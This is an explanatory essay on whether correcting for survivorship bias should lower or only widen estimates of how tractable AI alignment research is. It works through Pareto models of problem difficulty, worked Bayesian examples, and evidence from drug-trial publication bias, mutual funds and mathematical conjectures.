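# Whether correcting for survivorship bias should lower estimates of how tractable AI alignment is, or only make them less certain

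## The argument from past formalizations and the estimate built on it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people think they should do. Been Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, divides it into a technical question, how to encode human values in a machine, and a normative question about the values themselves. Some researchers working on the technical question train, test and inspect existing AI models, while others look for definitions and theorems that would hold for any sufficiently capable system. Supporters of the search for theorems argue partly from history. People have turned vague questions into mathematics before, sometimes decades before the machines that needed it existed, and supporters take this as a sign that the same will happen with alignment. Critics answer that the failed attempts have been forgotten.

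The tractability of alignment is how much the chance of solving it rises with a given increase in the resources spent on it. A problem is fairly tractable if doubling the number of researchers would raise that chance from 10% to 40%, but not if it would raise it only to 11%. Formalization means turning a vague question into a mathematical one, so that people who disagree about the answer can check who is right. For example, it might replace "When does one thing cause another?" with "Given these measurements, and this diagram of which variable influences which, how would the death rate change if every patient took the drug?"

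A base rate is the share of comparable past cases, together called the reference class, that had a given outcome. An outside-view forecast relies on the base rate alone, while an inside-view forecast relies on the details of the case at hand and the mechanisms at work in it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an outside-view forecast of when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Its inputs were the time, researchers and computing power that had gone into the attempt, and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. The remaining parameters came from analogous reference classes and common sense. An inside-view forecast of AGI would start from what existing systems cannot do and why.

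The appeal to past formalizations is an outside-view argument. Its reference class is vague problems that somebody tried to make mathematical.

### The record of successes

The argument took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers then worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director at the time, gave an early version in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), using causality as his example. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible, or possible only by experiment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that one can sometimes infer causal relations from data without an experiment. They used probabilistic graphical models, diagrams in which points stand for variables and lines for the dependencies between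 them. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

Muehlhauser expected research on "Friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI, to progress from philosophy to mathematics to engineering in the same way, with each sub-problem at its own stage. He named a few that had already advanced. One was superrationality, the philosophical idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to make the same choice, and so can cooperate. Participants in MIRI's workshops had mostly turned it into mathematics.

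He also gave a reason for caution. People are good at turning mathematics into engineering, he wrote, but seem "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. Some very sophisticated thinkers announced that it had solved the problem of inductive inference, but Muehlhauser thought it had not, for subtle reasons. A formalization can therefore look finished when it is not. Shimi (2021), in *Traps of formalization in deconfusion*, describes how this happens to individual researchers, who come to favour an inaccurate formal version of a question and forget the informal one they started with.

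Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser, put more weight on the history in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He proposed to find research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program. It would need a model of the world in which it could identify carbon atoms, and keep identifying them after learning that atoms consist of smaller things. Chess was once in the same position. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a calculating machine could not possibly play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly, given enough time, and more than four decades later Deep Blue beat the world champion without computing the full tree of possible games. According to Soares, Shannon had supplied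 the concepts that practical programmers needed.

The essay's fourth section defends this method by pointing to its record. Soares granted that humanity has been poor at predicting long-term trends in technology, but held that it has done reasonably well at working out the theory behind a technical problem decades before anyone needed it, "when we put sufficient effort into it". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing developed a theory of computation that proved useful once computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations after attempts to formalize uncertainty had led to paradoxes for hundreds of years. Shannon and his contemporaries did similar early work on chess. Soares judged MIRI's own questions, such as how an ideal reasoner would handle uncertainty about logical facts, to be about as general as Kolmogorov's, and concluded that people can foresee problems of this kind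 and work on them early.

He also required a problem to be "tractable", but he meant only that people could do productive mathematics on it now. This is weaker than tractability as defined above, because people can prove good theorems about a problem for years while barely raising the chance of solving it.

In the discussion under *MIRI's Approach*, Soares added Pearl to the list. The expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from hand-built databases with many ad hoc rules, and their builders could have said that the world is too messy for anything better. Soares wrote that they would have been wrong, because graphical models then replaced a whole class of such rules. Jacob Cannell, the reader he was answering, accepted that the models were a key theoretical development but disputed their reach. As he remembered it, they quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few areas, such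 as medical diagnosis, while ad hoc systems went on dominating robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks displaced most of them. Pearl's work clearly succeeded in making causality mathematical, but on Cannell's account the mathematics took over only some of the practical work. A forecaster should count the more limited, practical success, because that is the kind alignment needs.

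Some people who doubted MIRI's programme still granted a version of the argument. In 2017 a grant-maker with strong reservations about the institute's research described it as a kind of basic science, work that begins from a sense of being confused and lacking an explanation. The grant-maker observed that basic science in other fields appears to have done extremely well at finding important truths that few people could have foreseen, and gave Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing as examples. This reference class is wider than Soares's because it includes experimenters such as Faraday, whose success is little evidence about whether mathematics can make progress ahead of experiment.

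The argument is still used. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends the mathematical study of agents, systems that pursue goals, against the complaint that it involves no experiments. He doubts that experiments resolved any difficulties Turing had in writing his 1936 paper on computation. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out the general theory of computation a century early if they had believed the world depended on it, and he notes that much of the theory of quantum computing was developed before the machines. He hopes his own field might get far enough if it had as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had.

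### The failures nobody lists

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from successes when the failures are missing from the record. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, illustrates it with a story from Cicero. A believer showed Diagoras paintings of people who had survived at sea and said their prayers had saved them. Diagoras asked where the paintings were of those who had drowned.

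Applied to formalization, the objection is that a list of famous successes is nearly useless for telling whether success is common or rare, because people teach and write about the attempts that worked and have little reason to remember the others. Someone collecting famous formalizations would find Turing, Kolmogorov, Shannon and Pearl whether one serious attempt in two succeeded or one in two hundred. An anonymous commenter under Altair's essay calls this a "huge selection effect". The commenter first applies the point to pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful, then to deliberate formalization, arguing that computation may be unique in how neatly it can be formalized, and so a poor guide to most things people try to formalize. Agency might be like computation, or it might be like consciousness, about which, in the commenter's view, people have strong intuitions but no agreed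 formal theory.

Soares's best example, probability theory, shows how survivorship bias affects the record of past formalizations. Readers know about the centuries of paradox in probability because Kolmogorov eventually formalized the subject, which gave historians a success to write about. A subject that had paradoxes for just as long but was never formalized would be much less well known, and it wouldn't appear on a list of precedents.

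Some critics conclude more from the objection than it establishes. It removes a reason to think that formalization usually works, but it provides no count of failures. The commenter also asserts that approaches without constant experimental feedback "almost universally fail", but this claim about a rate rests on the same incomplete record. Another participant, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that base rates leave out how much the successes are worth. In aysja's view, concepts such as information theory and the Turing machine account for a very large share of scientific progress. Their value may well justify pursuing approaches that are unlikely to succeed, but an estimate of tractability needs the chance of success, which this argument doesn't provide.

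### A model of problems of unknown difficulty

Soares's proviso about sufficient effort is fine in a description of past cases but causes a problem in a forecast. If "sufficient" means whatever amount turns out to be needed, then sufficient effort will solve any problem that has a solution. A forecaster wants to know how much effort is likely to be needed and how much progress the next increase in resources will bring.

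Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to think about problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they cannot guess even to within a factor of ten in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers and writing down a concrete description of human values.

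The model gives each problem a threshold, D, its difficulty. Until people have spent D units of resources they have nothing, and once they have spent D they have the whole solution. Nobody knows D in advance, so what matters is how to spread belief over its possible values. Someone who is completely ignorant of the scale of the problem should hold beliefs that look the same whether the unit is a researcher-day or a researcher-century, and only a power law has that property. Now let people spend z units without success. They have learned that D is greater than z, and when they cut off the excluded part of the power law, what remains is a Pareto distribution. For any amount x larger than z,

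chance that D exceeds x = (z/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha), the shape parameter, sets how fast the chance of success grows with resources. A higher α means an easier problem. Cotton-Barratt took the distribution from *Predicting AGI* (Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, 2013), a MIRI working paper that applied it to the time until researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI.

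It follows that after z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z. If a field has spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem without solving it and α is 0.5, the next researcher-year has a one in 2,000 chance of solving it. This chance falls as failures accumulate, because a problem that remains unsolved after more work is probably harder.

A single researcher-year is too small a step for most decisions, and a doubling of everything spent so far is a more natural one. Put x = 2z in the formula above. The chance that D exceeds 2z is (1/2)^α, or 2^(−α), so

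chance that a doubling succeeds = 1 − 2^(−α)

The unit-by-unit chances give the same result. Adding up α/u as u runs from z to 2z gives α ln 2, so the chance of no success over that stretch is e^(−α ln 2), or 2^(−α). The result doesn't depend on z, the amount of work already done. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 therefore has the same chance of success as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second step takes a thousand times as much work. For a tenfold increase, the chance of no success is 10^(−α).

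| Shape parameter α | Chance that a doubling succeeds | Chance that a tenfold increase succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |

In the model, α is the problem's tractability. Later in 2014, Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* used this reasoning to define mathematically the "tractability" factor that charity evaluators had been scoring by judgement.

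Few people have an intuition about α, so Cotton-Barratt suggested a cruder version with inputs that are easier to picture. The person making the estimate chooses the smallest amount of resources that could plausibly solve the problem and a ceiling, y, the largest amount it could plausibly need. Every doubling between the two is then treated as equally likely to contain the amount actually needed. After z units without success, the next unit succeeds with chance 1/(z(ln y − ln z)), which keeps the factor 1/z and replaces α with 1/(ln y − ln z). With 1,000 researcher-years spent and a ceiling of a million, the factor replacing α is about 0.14, and doubling the researcher-years spent has a 10% chance of solving the problem. Choosing the ceiling now requires a judgement about how hard such problems can get, and the critics' objection still applies if that judgement comes from thinking of famous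 solved problems.

The formula is best treated as a systematic way to express ignorance, because it has limits that matter for formalization in particular. A Pareto distribution implies that the problem certainly has a solution, but Cotton-Barratt pointed out that some problems will turn out to be impossible. He suggested multiplying by the probability p that a solution exists, so that with p at 80% and α at 0.5, a doubling has a 23% chance of success instead of 29%. The update on past failure also assumes that people would have recognised success. That assumption is safe for the Goldbach conjecture but much less safe for a theory of human values, as the premature celebration of Solomonoff induction suggests. The evidence for the Pareto shape is also thin. When a reader asked Cotton-Barratt whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had followed such a distribution, he named none,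 referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen, and said that he was not really defending that choice.

The estimate then depends on the value of α. Cotton-Barratt found it hard to see how anyone could derive it from first principles, and suggested estimating it from a very broad class of "problems people have successfully solved in the past". That class includes Turing's, Kolmogorov's, Shannon's and Pearl's problems, but excludes problems that have received just as much work and remain open, as well as those that a few people worked on for a decade and then dropped. An α estimated only from solved problems therefore relies on the same sample that the critics object to.

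The estimate therefore needs a survivorship correction for the missing failures, but it is not obvious whether this should lower the estimate, widen it, or do both. Lowering it means reducing the expected chance of success, so someone who had put the chance from a doubling at 29% might move to 16%. Widening it means spreading belief over a larger range around the same average. The same person would still expect 29% on average, but would now take seriously the possibility that the true figure is 5% or 53%. Critics of the success argument usually write as if the correction must lower the estimate, but they have shown only that an unknown number of failures is missing.

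## When the correction lowers the estimate and when it only widens it

Two forecasters can agree that the famous formalizations are a biased sample and still revise their estimates differently. To correct for the bias, they need to know how the list of successes affected their original estimates and at least whether failed attempts were more likely to be left out than successful ones.

If correcting for survivorship bias adds only possibilities below the old estimate of tractability, it widens the range and lowers the average. If it adds possibilities both above and below, the average may stay the same. The correction can therefore widen the range without changing the average only if it adds possibilities on both sides.

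### A list that would look the same at any success rate

Suppose a forecaster thinks serious attempts to formalize a vague question succeed either 60% or 10% of the time, and that the two rates are equally likely. Her expected success rate is 35%. Then somebody cites Turing, Kolmogorov and Shannon as three successes.

If she treats these as three attempts picked at random, the chance that all three succeeded is 0.6³, or 0.216, at the high rate and 0.1³, or 0.001, at the low rate. The evidence is therefore 216 times more probable under the high rate than under the low one (a likelihood ratio of 216). Her belief in the high rate rises from 50% to 99.5%, and her expected rate to about 60%.

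But the person who cited the three names was looking for successes, and would have found three whether the true rate was 60% or 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so she should go back to 35%, and the standard deviation of her estimate should grow from about 3 percentage points back to 25.

So the correction widens her estimate and lowers it from 60% to 35%, but not below where it started, because it only cancels an update she should not have made. A critic who hears the list, notices the bias and concludes that formalization fails more often than he used to think is also making a mistake, because a list biased toward successes is a poor reason to raise his estimate of the success rate but no reason to lower it.

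The likelihood ratio approaches 1 only as the number of attempts grows, because three successes have to exist before anyone can cite them. If people had made only five serious attempts, the chance of at least three successes would be 68% at the high rate and under 1% at the low rate, so the list would be strong evidence for the high rate. With twenty attempts, the chances are nearly 100% and 32%, and her estimate is 48%. With a hundred attempts, both chances are above 99%, and her estimate returns to 35%. People have presumably tried to make far more than a hundred things mathematical, so 35% is about right, but this depends on a guess about the number of attempts.

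She might still have good reasons to go lower. One is that the list is short. If sixty of a hundred attempts had succeeded, it would be a little odd that supporters keep naming the same four people. This is weak evidence, since speakers choose Turing and Shannon partly because listeners have heard of them. She has a better reason if she formed her 35% estimate by reading popular histories of science, because the famous successes had already influenced it and she should correct it too.

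The claim that formalization has sometimes worked needs no correction for survivorship bias, because one genuine success makes it true, however many failures people have forgotten. Part of Soares's argument is a claim of this kind. Turing's work alone is enough to refute the view that nobody can do useful theory decades before the machines exist. But one success only shows that the success rate is above zero, which doesn't help a forecaster choose between 10% and 60%.

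### Failures that somebody has recovered

Now suppose a historian finds the failures. Her record covers ten problems, each still unsolved after 1 unit of work when the record begins. People solved four of them, after 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in total. The other six were still unsolved at 32 units, where the record stops. Statisticians call these six cases censored, because we know only that each needs more than 32 units.

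The Pareto model described above turns this record into an estimate of the shape parameter α. A problem solved at x units contributes α·x^(−α−1) to the likelihood, the probability of seeing this record if α had a given value. A problem still unsolved at x units contributes x^(−α), the chance that its difficulty is greater than x. Multiplying the contributions together and finding the α that makes the product largest gives

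α = (number of problems solved) / (sum of ln x over all the problems)

The four solved problems took one, two, three and four doublings of the original unit, ten in total. Four solutions in ten doublings gives α = 4/(10 ln 2), or 0.58, and a 33% chance that the next doubling solves a problem. Each of the six unsolved problems went through five doublings without a solution, which adds thirty more. With four solutions in forty doublings, α falls to 0.14 and the chance to 9.5%.

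A forecaster who follows Cotton-Barratt's suggestion to estimate α from solved problems gets 0.58. In this example, that estimate makes a doubling look more than three times as valuable as it is.

When somebody has found the missing failures, the right correction lowers the estimate and makes the forecaster more certain of it. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of solved problems, so it is half of α whether or not the failures are included. One standard error either way gives a range of 18% to 45% for the solved problems alone and 5% to 14% for the full record, which is narrower in percentage points.

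The historian has to find out how much work went into each failure. If people had dropped the six unsolved problems after 2 units of work each, the record would hold four solutions in sixteen doublings, and the chance would be 22% instead of 9.5%. She also has to assume that people stopped for reasons unrelated to how hard the rest of the problem was. The 9.5% figure is too high if they gave up because they could see that the problem was hopeless, and too low if their funding ran out when they were close to solving it.

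### Failures that nobody has counted

No historian has such a record for formalization. A more realistic forecaster knows of the four solved problems and strongly suspects there were others. Suppose she believes any forgotten problems were still unsolved at 32 units, but has no idea how many there were.

| Forgotten unsolved problems | Solutions per doubling | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
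|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 in 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 in 20 | 18% |
| 6 | 4 in 40 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 4 in 110 | 3.6% |

No assumption about forgotten failures can raise the estimate above the uncorrected 33%, because each forgotten failure adds doublings without adding a solution, which lowers α. If she gives the table's four rows equal weight, her average is 16%.

The correction cannot only widen her estimate. Its average would stay at 33% only if she were certain that no failures were missing, and then there would be nothing to correct. She could still say that 33% is the single most likely value if she thinks zero is the most likely number of forgotten problems. But the expected chance of success is what matters for a decision, and any real doubt that the record is complete lowers it.

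In this model the correction lowers the estimate, but how far depends almost entirely on the forecaster's opinion about failures she has not seen. The 16% comes from giving equal weight to four arbitrary rows, and someone who thought twenty forgotten failures was a low guess would end up under 4%.

### Selection that could run either way

The reasoning so far depends on the assumption that only failures are missing from the record. That is a natural assumption about a list that supporters of formalization drew up, but a weaker one about the history of ideas in general. Some problems, like the Goldbach conjecture, are famous because they are very hard and nobody has solved them, and some successes attract little notice. A. K. Erlang worked out the mathematics of telephone traffic in the early twentieth century, but none of the lists of precedents described above includes him. If the forgotten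 attempts include many such successes, the correction could raise the estimate.

Suppose the historian, having found the six failures, also finds some forgotten problems that people solved at 2 units each. Each one adds one solution and one doubling. Twenty of them would bring the record to twenty-four solutions in sixty doublings, which returns the chance to 33%, where it was before she found any failures. It would therefore take twenty easy successes to offset the six failures, and it is doubtful whether problems that easy belong in a reference class for alignment.

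A general formula covers both directions:

success rate among recorded attempts = success rate among all attempts + Cov(success, recorded) / P(recorded)

Here P(recorded) is the share of attempts that got into the record. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if successes are more likely than failures to get in, negative if they are less likely, and zero if they are equally likely. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derived a version of this for advertising systems, which score thousands of candidates and then filter them in several stages. They concluded that nobody can predict the sign of the error in advance. In their simulation on public data about video viewing, the error moved in the same direction whether they kept the candidates that a second model ranked highest or the ones it ranked lowest.

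A forecaster who doesn't know which way the correction should go can still work out how wrong she could be. The usual method, generally credited to the economist Charles Manski, is to fill in the missing cases in the worst possible way, then in the best possible way, and report the interval between the two results. If she knows of 8 successes and believes there were 24 other attempts whose results she has never seen, the success rate could be anywhere from 25% (8 in 32), if all 24 failed, to 100%, if they all succeeded. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* that bounds of this kind need very few assumptions but tend to be wide in practice, as they are here.

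This is the strongest case for only widening the estimate. The bounds don't favour any value between 25% and 100%, so the midpoint of 62.5% should not be read as an estimate. Someone who had already estimated 60% has no reason to change that figure, since it falls well within the bounds.

I would not push that too far, a careful forecaster might add, because the argument depends on where the 60% came from.

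If she got her estimate by reading the 8 successes as a 100% success rate, it started at the top of the interval, and any belief that failures are missing lowers it. The bounds support leaving an estimate unchanged only if it did not come from the biased record.

Widening the range without lowering the central estimate assumes that the unseen attempts went as well, on average, as the recorded ones. Suppose the record shows 8 successes and 4 failures, and another 20 attempts are unseen. The recorded success rate is 67%, but the rate across all 32 attempts could be anywhere from 25% to 87.5%. Keeping 67% as the central estimate means expecting two-thirds of the unseen attempts to have succeeded. If only one-third are expected to have succeeded, the estimate falls to 46%.

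Medical statisticians have a similar tool for unpublished studies. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bound that John Copas and Dan Jackson derived in 2004. If all the studies have the same spread σ and a share p of them were published, the average published result can be wrong by at most σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve to its left. The largest possible error is 0.35σ if a fifth of the studies are missing, 0.80σ if half are, and 1.27σ if three quarters are. The bound is the same in both directions because it assumes nothing about whether good or bad results went unpublished. It does assume that more precise studies are more likely to be published. Hu and colleagues showed that some common models of selective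 publication violate this assumption, so they derived bounds for a wider class of models.

Outside information can shrink such intervals. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from limits on how likely any person is to enter a sample, then narrows the interval using facts such as the survey's response rate or the direction in which some characteristic affects participation. The same reasoning works for the 8 successes and 4 failures. Let r be how many times as likely a success is as a failure to enter the record. The true rate is then 8/(8 + 4r). If r could be anything from one half to five, the rate lies between 29% and 80%. If the forecaster is sure that successes are at least as likely as failures to enter the record, r is at least 1, and the rate is at most 67%, which is the recorded rate. Knowing the direction of selection,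 even without its size, therefore makes the interval extend only below the recorded rate instead of on both sides of it. The method needs some recorded failures, because for 8 successes and no failures the formula gives 100% whatever r is.

Widening an estimate of α without changing its average can still lower the forecast chance of success, because that chance does not rise linearly with α. A forecaster who is sure that α is 0.5 would give a tenfold increase in resources a 68% chance of success. If she instead thought α was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average would be the same but the chance would fall to 54%. For a doubling of resources, the chance would fall only from 29% to 27%. A forecaster who says she will widen her estimate without lowering it should specify whether she is keeping the average α or the chance of success fixed.

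### Where people later counted the failures

In a few fields, researchers have found the missing cases, so the size of the correction is known. Antidepressants are the best example. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must report all of its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. Researchers can therefore compare the trials published in journals with a list that includes trials regardless of their results.

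*Reporting bias in medical research* describes 74 trials of twelve older drugs. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 that were negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published suggested a positive result. The success rate in the journals was therefore 94%, compared with 51% in the FDA's assessment.

The average benefit fell much less. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports an effect size, the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, of 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, about a quarter lower. For four newer drugs it fell from 0.29 to 0.24, and with only the doses the FDA had clearly approved, the two sources agreed. The appeal to past formalizations relies on a count of successes, so the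 drop from 94% to 51% is the closer comparison.

Worst-case bounds can also fail, as these trials show. Someone who knew only the published results and the number of missing trials would have seen 51 published trials, 48 of them apparently positive, and 23 unpublished, and so would have put the share of positive trials between 65% and 96%. The true figure, 51%, lies outside that range because the bounds allow for missing trials but assume the published ones are reported correctly, and 11 of those were failures presented as successes. The doubts about Solomonoff induction and Pearl's graphical models suggest that formalization has the same problem. If some of its famous successes are only partial, even the lower bound is too high.

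In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, effect sizes fell for all twelve drugs, by between 10% (fluoxetine) and 41% (nefazodone), so no standard discount would have worked for every drug. The usual visual check is a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision so that a gap may show where small disappointing studies are missing. The funnel plots gave no sign of a problem for any of the drugs, so people looking only at the published trials could not tell how much was missing.

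The correction was smaller for antipsychotic drugs than for antidepressants. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* attributes this to the antipsychotics' larger effects, which left companies with fewer failures to hide. Two thirds of the antipsychotic trials were positive, compared with half of the antidepressant trials. This complicates correcting an estimate of formalization, because the size of the correction depends on the true success rate, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

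Survivorship bias in mutual fund returns grows with the length of the sample. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The vanished funds had underperformed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out inflated average annual returns by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than fifteen years. This is because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one, so a longer sample gives more of the poor performers time to close. The list of famous formalizations covers centuries, so if people abandon research programmes in a similar way, its bias should be relatively large.

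Finance also has an example of overcorrection. Funds close partly because of bad luck, so a closed fund's record makes its manager look less skilled than he was. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, estimated that this effect understates average skill by about 1% a year. The later version, as summarised by Larocco (2013) in *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*, gives 0.43%. Similarly, an abandoned formalization may have been a good idea whose funder lost patience. This is a reason to treat it as a censored case, unsolved after a certain amount of work, rather than as proof that nobody could have solved the problem.

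### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained about forecasters who notice a bias towards some conclusion, move their estimate away from that conclusion, and call this the outside view. He thought they were relying on the good reputation of reference-class forecasting without doing the work it requires. They decide by intuition how far to move, and they don't consider other biases that might push the same way or the opposite way. Kokotajlo allowed that intuitive correction may be a valid technique, but he didn't think it should be called the outside view.

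Some readers disagreed with him about the vocabulary, including a reviewer who thought "outside view" still marked a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That disagreement doesn't affect his complaint about bias correction, which applies to anyone who hears "survivorship bias" and cuts an estimate of tractability by a third.

He is right about the size of the correction. In the example with four solved problems, the estimate fell to 18% if the forecaster imagined two forgotten failures and to 3.6% if the forecaster imagined twenty. Borrowing a number from another field doesn't help much, because corrections ranged from 10% to 41% even within one class of drugs under one regulator.

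His point about opposing biases is harder to judge. Researchers have measured some of these biases, including Linnainmaa's. Another is that successes sometimes disappear too. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, found that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of American share funds merged or closed within the next five years, as did 10% of the best-performing quarter. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) removes survivorship bias by starting from every fund that existed ten years earlier. But it counts a fund as a success only if it survived and beat its passive rivals, so a good fund that merged into another counts as a failure. By this measure, 25% of active funds succeeded.

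Still, where people have added up the biases, the correction has usually been downward. Linnainmaa found that most fund managers trailed the market after fees even after he allowed for their bad luck. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2025) is the clearest test, because so many of the missing cases were successes. Ranse reconstructed nine years of an index of small Indian companies and found that a third of all the companies that had ever been in it left because they had grown too big. Even so, the companies still in the index at the end had returned 26.2% a year, against 21.2% for the full set. He had to infer past membership from trading volumes, so the exact gap is uncertain. These examples are also a selected sample, since researchers look for hidden failures mostly where they already suspect them.

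The direction of the bias is not really in doubt for the list of Turing, Kolmogorov, Shannon and Pearl. Soares and others chose those names because they had succeeded, so success and being on the list covary positively by construction. Opposing biases are a serious problem for someone who surveys the whole history of science without knowing why some attempts are famous, but they do little to support an estimate that came from a list of precedents.

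The forecaster with the two hypotheses didn't need to guess how many failures were missing. She stopped treating the list as evidence and went back to 35%, so her own earlier beliefs determined the size of the correction. Kokotajlo's objection rules out lowering the estimate further, below 35%, by citing survivorship bias alone.

### The cases side by side

| What the forecaster knows | Central estimate | Range | Example |
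|---|---|---|---|
| The list would hold only successes whatever the true rate | Returns to its value before the list, and no lower | Returns to its earlier, wider spread | 60% falls to 35% |
| The failures, and the work that went into each | Falls | Narrows in percentage points | 33% falls to 9.5% |
| Failures are missing, but not how many | Falls by an amount that depends on her guess | Widens downward only | 33% becomes 3.6% to 33%, averaging 16% |
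| Attempts are missing, but not whether they mostly failed | Stays put only if she expects unseen attempts to have gone as well as recorded ones | Widens on both sides of an estimate inside the bounds | 8 successes and 24 unseen attempts give 25% to 100% |
| Only that formalization has sometimes worked | No change | No change | One genuine success is enough |

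## Finding past attempts that were not selected for success

To count failures accurately, a forecaster needs a list of problems that someone wrote before anyone knew how they would turn out. She can then follow every problem, including the ones people dropped. Whoever wrote the list may have chosen the problems poorly, but could not have chosen them because they had been solved.

Pure mathematics comes closest to having lists of attempts that were not selected for success, because mathematicians publish their conjectures with a date. Attempts to formalize a vague question mathematically rarely come with a date or a definition of success. The best data are therefore about work on conjectures, which only partly resembles formalization.

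### How long conjectures stay open

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, has the simplest dataset. As Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, its researchers searched Wikipedia for conjectures in 2014 and recorded when each one was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. In 2020 they rechecked the list and marked every conjecture whose status had changed. Only the outcomes from 2014 to 2020 meet the strict standard of a list fixed in advance, because Wikipedia's editors already knew the earlier ones.

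Some of the conjectures were still open and had no final waiting time, so the researchers used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers apply when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 20 years and another after 60, and the other three are still open after 30, 80 and 100 years. At 20 years, one of the five open conjectures is solved, so the estimated share still open drops to 4/5, or 80%. The conjecture that is only 30 years old then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be open at 60 years. At 60 years, one of the remaining three is solved, so the share drops to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. Someone who looked only at the two solved conjectures would conclude that every conjecture is solved within 60 years.

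The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures stay open for at least 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture of any age has a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year and a 6% chance in any given decade.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, estimated a somewhat shorter wait from 144 conjectures on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. Their preferred model gives each open conjecture a 1% chance of being settled each year, or a half-life of 69 years. They also tried three other curves but had too little data to tell them apart.

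Hisano and Sornette were responding to a forecast in *New Scientist* of when somebody would settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland had based that forecast on 18 solved problems and put the chance of an answer by 2024 at about 50%. A reader objected that they had looked only at problems people had solved. Hisano and Sornette included the open conjectures and got 41%, so the survivorship correction looks small.

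If P versus NP had a 1% chance of being resolved each year, it had only an 11% chance of being resolved in the twelve years from 2012 to 2024, and it was not. A reader might doubt that the chance was small, because the same rate gives 41% over the 53 years since 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But 41 of those years had already passed without an answer by 2012.

Years are a poor measure of resources, but a rough conversion is possible. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Suppose the total work behind a typical conjecture also grows by 2% a year, so that it doubles every 35 years. A constant chance per year is then also a constant chance per doubling, as in the Pareto model, and

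α = yearly chance of a solution / yearly growth in total work

This gives an α of 0.5 for Hisano and Sornette's data and 0.3 for AI Impacts' data, or a 29% and a 19% chance that a conjecture is solved each time total work doubles. Hisano and Sornette suspected that the number of mathematicians had grown faster than the population. If total work grew by 4% a year, the chances fall to 16% and 10%.

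Bergal lists several ways in which remembered conjectures may mislead. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. They probably also remember recently solved conjectures better, which probably shortens the estimate too, because the number of conjectures has grown so fast that many of those solved recently had not been open for long. Especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the estimate too long. Hisano and Sornette thought this bias severe, because a conjecture solved within a few years seldom becomes well known enough for an encyclopedia. Bergal adds that the last hundred years of the data contain few points, which makes them unreliable but doesn't bias them in either direction. Nobody has measured these biases against one another, so even in the best dataset the direction of the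 remaining error is uncertain. The rates also come from before AI systems began to settle famous conjectures.

### From a stated conjecture to a vague question

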